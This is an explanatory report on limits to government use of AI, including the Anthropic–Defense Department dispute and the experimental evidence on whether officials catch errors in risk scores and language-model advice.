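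On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would prevent contractors from using its models in their work for the military. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. The agreement allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by referring to existing laws and policies. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

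Anthropic sued in March 2026. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Civilian agencies could therefore use Anthropic's models in April, but the company remained excluded from Defense Department contracts.

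The government also tried to change civilian purchasing. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for many federal agencies, proposed a clause requiring suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose, which M-25-22 does not require. The systems could not refuse a task on the basis of the supplier's own policies. The draft also barred suppliers from training models on government data. It would have given agencies more control over their data but removed a possible limit on what they did.

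### Who should set the limits

The argument for letting the government set the limits on its own use of AI is that voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, while the public has no say over a company's executives. If suppliers set the limits, an agency's powers could depend on which product it bought, and a company might withdraw a system that soldiers or caseworkers relied on.

The argument for the supplier is that nobody should have to sell a product for a use they consider dangerous, and that developers may know more than their customers about how a model fails. Legality is also an uncertain limit, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and any court ruling against them may come years later.

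The two positions can often coexist, because a company can decline to sell and the government can buy from someone else. OpenAI's agreement shows that one company's refusal may prevent little. The conflict is much harder to avoid when the government punishes a company for refusing, or depends so heavily on one supplier that it cannot switch to another.

### Someone wrongly refused a service

Neither side's argument would help Dana much, because checking a claim for rent support is lawful and a supplier is unlikely to consider it dangerous. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are more relevant to her case because they forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as essential government services and migration. As written, this is stricter than UK law, which now allows many such decisions if the department provides safeguards. But Dana cannot enforce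 OpenAI's policies, and the company may not know how a department is using its model.

An AI model might summarise a claimant's file and leave out the letter that proves her rent. If an official relies on the summary and refuses the claim, the department may well have complied with the supplier's terms, because it used the model lawfully and a human made the decision. The claimant can appeal against the refusal, but she cannot use the department's contractual rights to test the model or demand records from the supplier.

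The department could blame the software, and the supplier could reply that the official should have read the file. Michigan's claimants spent years in court before a judge ruled that a jury could decide whether the suppliers were liable. A contract can also make wrong refusals more likely, as Medicare's may by paying contractors a share of the savings. A better contract could require the supplier to keep each summary and help the department give it to anyone who appeals. Dana could then see that the letter was missing, but she would still need the department to correct its decision.

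## Whether officials catch a system's errors: the experiments

British and American officials often defend an automated system by saying that a person makes the final decision. Experiments suggest this alone is weak protection against errors. Reviewers have improved on software in some settings and made its results worse in others, and warnings or explanations have often failed to help. The best results come from child welfare, where staff could check a score against records and the details of a call.

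### Three ways review can fail

An official may accept a wrong output (automation bias). She may also override a correct one (algorithm aversion), perhaps because she has seen the software make mistakes. Or she may follow advice selectively, for instance by trusting a high fraud score for a foreign claimant but questioning the same score for a British one.

Review improves decisions only if officials correct more errors than they add. Suppose a system recommends whether to pay each of 200 claims and is right about 180 of them. Two officials, Helen and Mark, each review all 200 recommendations and overturn 20.

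| | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations overturned | Claims decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 180 (90%) |
| Helen | 15 of 20 | 5 of 180 | 190 (95%) |
| Mark | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 164 (82%) |

The share of correct decisions after review is *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, where *a* is the share of outputs that are right, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that an official corrects and *o* is the share of right outputs that she overturns. Review helps when (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*, which is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate. An official who corrects half the errors of a system that is 90% accurate will make the results worse if she overturns more than about 5.6% of its correct outputs. If the system were 60% accurate and she still corrected half its errors, she could overturn up to a third of its correct outputs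 before making the results worse.

### Green's argument and the replies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other documents that call for people to oversee government software. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement, but an agency can get round the restriction by adding an official who approves everything. Others let officials use their discretion, but most of the research Green reviewed found that people are poor judges of when to depart from a system's advice.

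The strictest policies required "meaningful" oversight. None defined the term, but they generally expected officials to be able to overrule the system, understand it and consider all relevant information. Green argued that officials often make decisions worse when they overrule systems, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice, and that automation bias persists after training.

He concluded that requiring human review gives faulty systems undeserved legitimacy. An agency can keep software it would otherwise have to fix or abandon, and blame a junior employee when something goes wrong. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect face recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

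Green thinks courts can make the same mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argued that the score is pointless unless it can change some sentences, and that if it can, it needs to be accurate and fair.

He proposed that before an agency uses a system, it publish its reasons for using it and evidence that staff can oversee it, then wait for public review and approval. He did not want to remove people from decisions.

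Others drew narrower conclusions from similar evidence. Walter (2023) recommended using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. An article in The Parliament Magazine argued that oversight sometimes works and that the EU's AI Act should require tests of it. These writers agree with Green that agencies should have evidence before they rely on a reviewer, but they differ over how far that evidence would justify using a system. Green thinks that even perfect review would make some systems seem legitimate when they are unjust even if they work as intended, such as some kinds of surveillance. That objection is weaker for a benefits calculator, where an official who reliably caught wrongful refusals would solve much of the problem.

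Human oversight can also be defended without relying on error rates, because a person can listen to a claimant and consider circumstances that no programmer foresaw. Green accepts this and would leave decisions that need a lot of discretion mainly to people. This argument supports giving officials time with claimants, but it does little to justify a quick approval on a screen.

The claim about legitimacy is harder to test than the claim about errors, because it concerns how agencies would behave without the promise of review. The benefits department's fraud model fits Green's account fairly well, because the department relied heavily on the fact that an official makes the decision when it argued for continuing to use the model despite unequal referrals.

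### Experiments with risk scores and recommendations

Much of the early evidence comes from laypeople. In online experiments in 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked participants to make predictions with and without a risk score. The score could make them more accurate, but when they departed from it, they were usually wrong to do so. They also showed racial bias in how they used it. In a 2021 experiment with 2,140 laypeople, Green and Chen found that seeing a score made people give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A score might therefore change how a judge decides even if she never accepts one uncritically. However, the participants were not judges and had no defendant in front of them.

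Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow advice selectively. Participants made decisions about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. In a first study of 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from software than one from a human expert. In a second study of 904 people, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from software or a person again made no significant difference.

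The researchers then repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and did not find the selective pattern. They had surveyed the officials soon after a national scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, and they thought the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The result is encouraging, but officials may become less alert as memories of the scandal fade.

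The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist software they knew could discriminate. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the professionals earned more if they chose well.

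The researchers randomly gave the professionals no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. They warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. Those without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

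These professionals often went against the software's recommendations. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They therefore ignored much of the useful advice and still let the biased advice change whom they chose. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

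### Experiments with language models

Officials now also get advice as fluent text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports an experiment with GPT-3.5, which newer models have since surpassed. Participants got 55% of questions right on their own, where guessing would have given 50%. After talking to the model, they got 71% right, but the model alone got 75%.

After a conversation with the model, people moved towards its answer whether or not it was right. The shift averaged 1.51 in log-odds when the model was right and 0.80 when it was wrong, so people could partly tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who began by thinking the model's answer 50% likely would end up at about 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong.

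*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, closer to benefits work, with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Of these caseworkers, 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many suggestions were wrong. The other 31, the control group, saw no suggestions.

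| Share of chatbot suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53% to 73% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but its wrong suggestions did harm. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds, so they got questions wrong that they could probably have answered correctly alone. Caseworkers also ignored some good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% by accepting every suggestion.

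The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment shows what happens when people can check the software only against what they already know. About 37% of participants failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted in real life too. The caseworkers advise applicants and do not decide claims, but government officials who use similar chatbots could make the same two kinds of mistake.

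Even software that staff like may not improve their work. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a language model with officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado (*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*). When a worker and a former employer gave different accounts, the model suggested points to follow up and drafted questions for the official to edit. Better questions could prevent wrong decisions. Michigan's system accused so many innocent people partly for lack of a suitable question.

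In a randomised trial on past cases, officials rated the tool highly, and the questions they wrote with it were better than those in Colorado's records. But officials in the trial who worked without the tool wrote equally good questions just as quickly. Taking part in a trial may have made both groups more careful. If the state had compared the tool only with its old records, it would have concluded that the tool worked. The trial also suggested that the tool might make work more consistent between officials.

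Managers may not know when staff are relying on a model. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey covering several countries, found that public workers had mostly taken up ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini on their own rather than through their employers. Frontline staff used such tools at least as much as their colleagues but knew less about the rules. Without a record of when officials consult a chatbot, a department cannot check how well they review its advice.

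### The child welfare score in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reporting suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20 for most calls.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool works. Developers trained two models on calls from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the chance that a child will go into foster care, and the other the chance that someone will report the child again. Both use records of the family's contact with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services. The tool converts each estimate into one of 20 bands, where 20 means the riskiest 5%, and shows staff the highest score either model gives any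 child on the call.

Suppose a neighbour reports concerns about two brothers. The elder scores 12 for foster care and 15 for another report, and the younger scores 9 and 17. Staff see 17, the highest of the four scores. If either boy had scored 18 or more for foster care, the tool would have labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, although staff could still have closed it with a supervisor's approval.

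For a time after the launch, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, including some about parts of a family's history. Many scores were only slightly wrong, but some were far too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared staff's decisions with what the tool should have shown, an experiment that would have been unethical to set up on purpose.

Staff often resisted the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Their suspicions seem to have been sound. After a social worker visited, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

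Staff were less successful at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of the cases it labelled mandatory by mistake.

The study lacked random assignment, the recalculated score was still only a prediction, and some scores changed because new facts had emerged about a family, not because of the fault. But the staff were experienced, the calls were real and the software's mistakes were not staged, so the study is better evidence about officials than an online experiment with laypeople.

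### Race, and later criticism of the tool

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues studied whether staff made the tool's effects more or less equal by race. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), they corrected their earlier results after the county sent them better data. The table covers calls where staff could choose whether to investigate.

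| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The researchers concluded that staff had reduced the tool's racial disparity. This is true only in comparison with a hypothetical system in which the software made every decision. The actual disparity hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. Staff seem to have stopped the tool from making the disparity worse, which is a benefit of human review but a weak argument for the tool. The hypothetical system would also have investigated more children, and a stricter cut-off could have produced a different disparity.

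The correction also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it. The original figures were 51.0% for the tool and 46.5% for staff. With the new data, staff were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer thought they could say which was better. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because an investigation can itself affect whether a child goes into care.

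*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the tool made decisions more complex and left call screeners to mitigate its biases. This resembles Green's complaint, since the county introduced the software to help staff and then depended on staff to correct it. In January 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns that the tool could discriminate against families with disabilities. The American Civil Liberties Union found in 2021 that 26 states had considered using predictive software in child welfare.

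### A randomised trial of a similar score

The strongest evidence for combining staff and software comes from another US county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were always free to ignore it.

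Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases were handled by teams that could see the score. These teams did not investigate more families overall, but they made better choices about which ones to investigate. Their notes suggest that they used the score as a prompt to discuss what had changed in a family with a troubling history, rather than simply following it. Grimon and Mills estimated that the teams also did better than the score would have done alone. They could not test this directly because letting the software decide would have been illegal.

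The trial's results call for some caution because the tool's developers led the research programme it was part of, but the researchers registered their plans in advance and measured harm with independent hospital records. The evidence on race is weaker, because only 4% of the children were Black and the apparent narrowing of differences in harm between groups was not statistically significant.

These results contradict any general claim that officials cannot use a risk score well. They are consistent with Green's proposal, because he wanted agencies to produce this sort of evidence before adopting a system.

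### What seems to help reviewers

Among the things that might help officials catch a system's errors, independent information has the best support. Allegheny's staff could listen to the caller's account and look up records that the faulty score had left out, and the teams in the randomised trial also had information that the software lacked. Neither study randomly varied how much information staff had, so the effect of information is hard to separate from that of experience or teamwork. But an official who sees only the score has almost no basis for correcting it.

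How much time officials have and how easily they can correct an error probably matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to fix a mistake when fixing it took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data is much less serious than deciding a benefit claim, but an official with a long queue has a similar reason to accept the system's suggestion. The public does not know how long clinicians in Medicare's trial of AI-assisted approval spend on a request before they refuse it.

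The evidence that training helps is mixed. Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. They had more training in making decisions but also differed from the public in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The study also suggests that teaching people to distrust bad advice will not automatically make them accept good advice. Allegheny's staff had learned to judge cases before the score existed, but newer recruits may never practise judging cases without it.

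Explaining how the software works has helped people catch its errors less than hoped. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

Hiding a system's score from officials keeps them from being swayed by it. The Department for Work and Pensions does this with its fraud model, but has not published a comparison with officials who can see the score. This is practical only when software chooses cases for review, because officials have to see a recommendation to use it. A partial alternative is to make officials record their own view before seeing the recommendation. Green cites laboratory studies in which this improved decisions, but participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment gave their own answers first and still moved towards the model's mistakes.

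*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies also measure how often officials overrule a system. It argues that an official who never does so, or does so seemingly at random, is not providing meaningful oversight. UK law similarly distinguishes real involvement from token approval. But the proposal is untested, and the rate alone can mislead. Two officials could each overrule the system in 10% of cases, with one improving its decisions and the other making them much worse.

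To tell Helen and Mark apart, an agency would need to know the right answers. It could re-examine a random sample of finished cases, and it could also add test cases with known answers to the normal queue, some with correct recommendations and some with deliberate errors. Helen would catch most of the planted errors, and Mark would miss nearly all of them.
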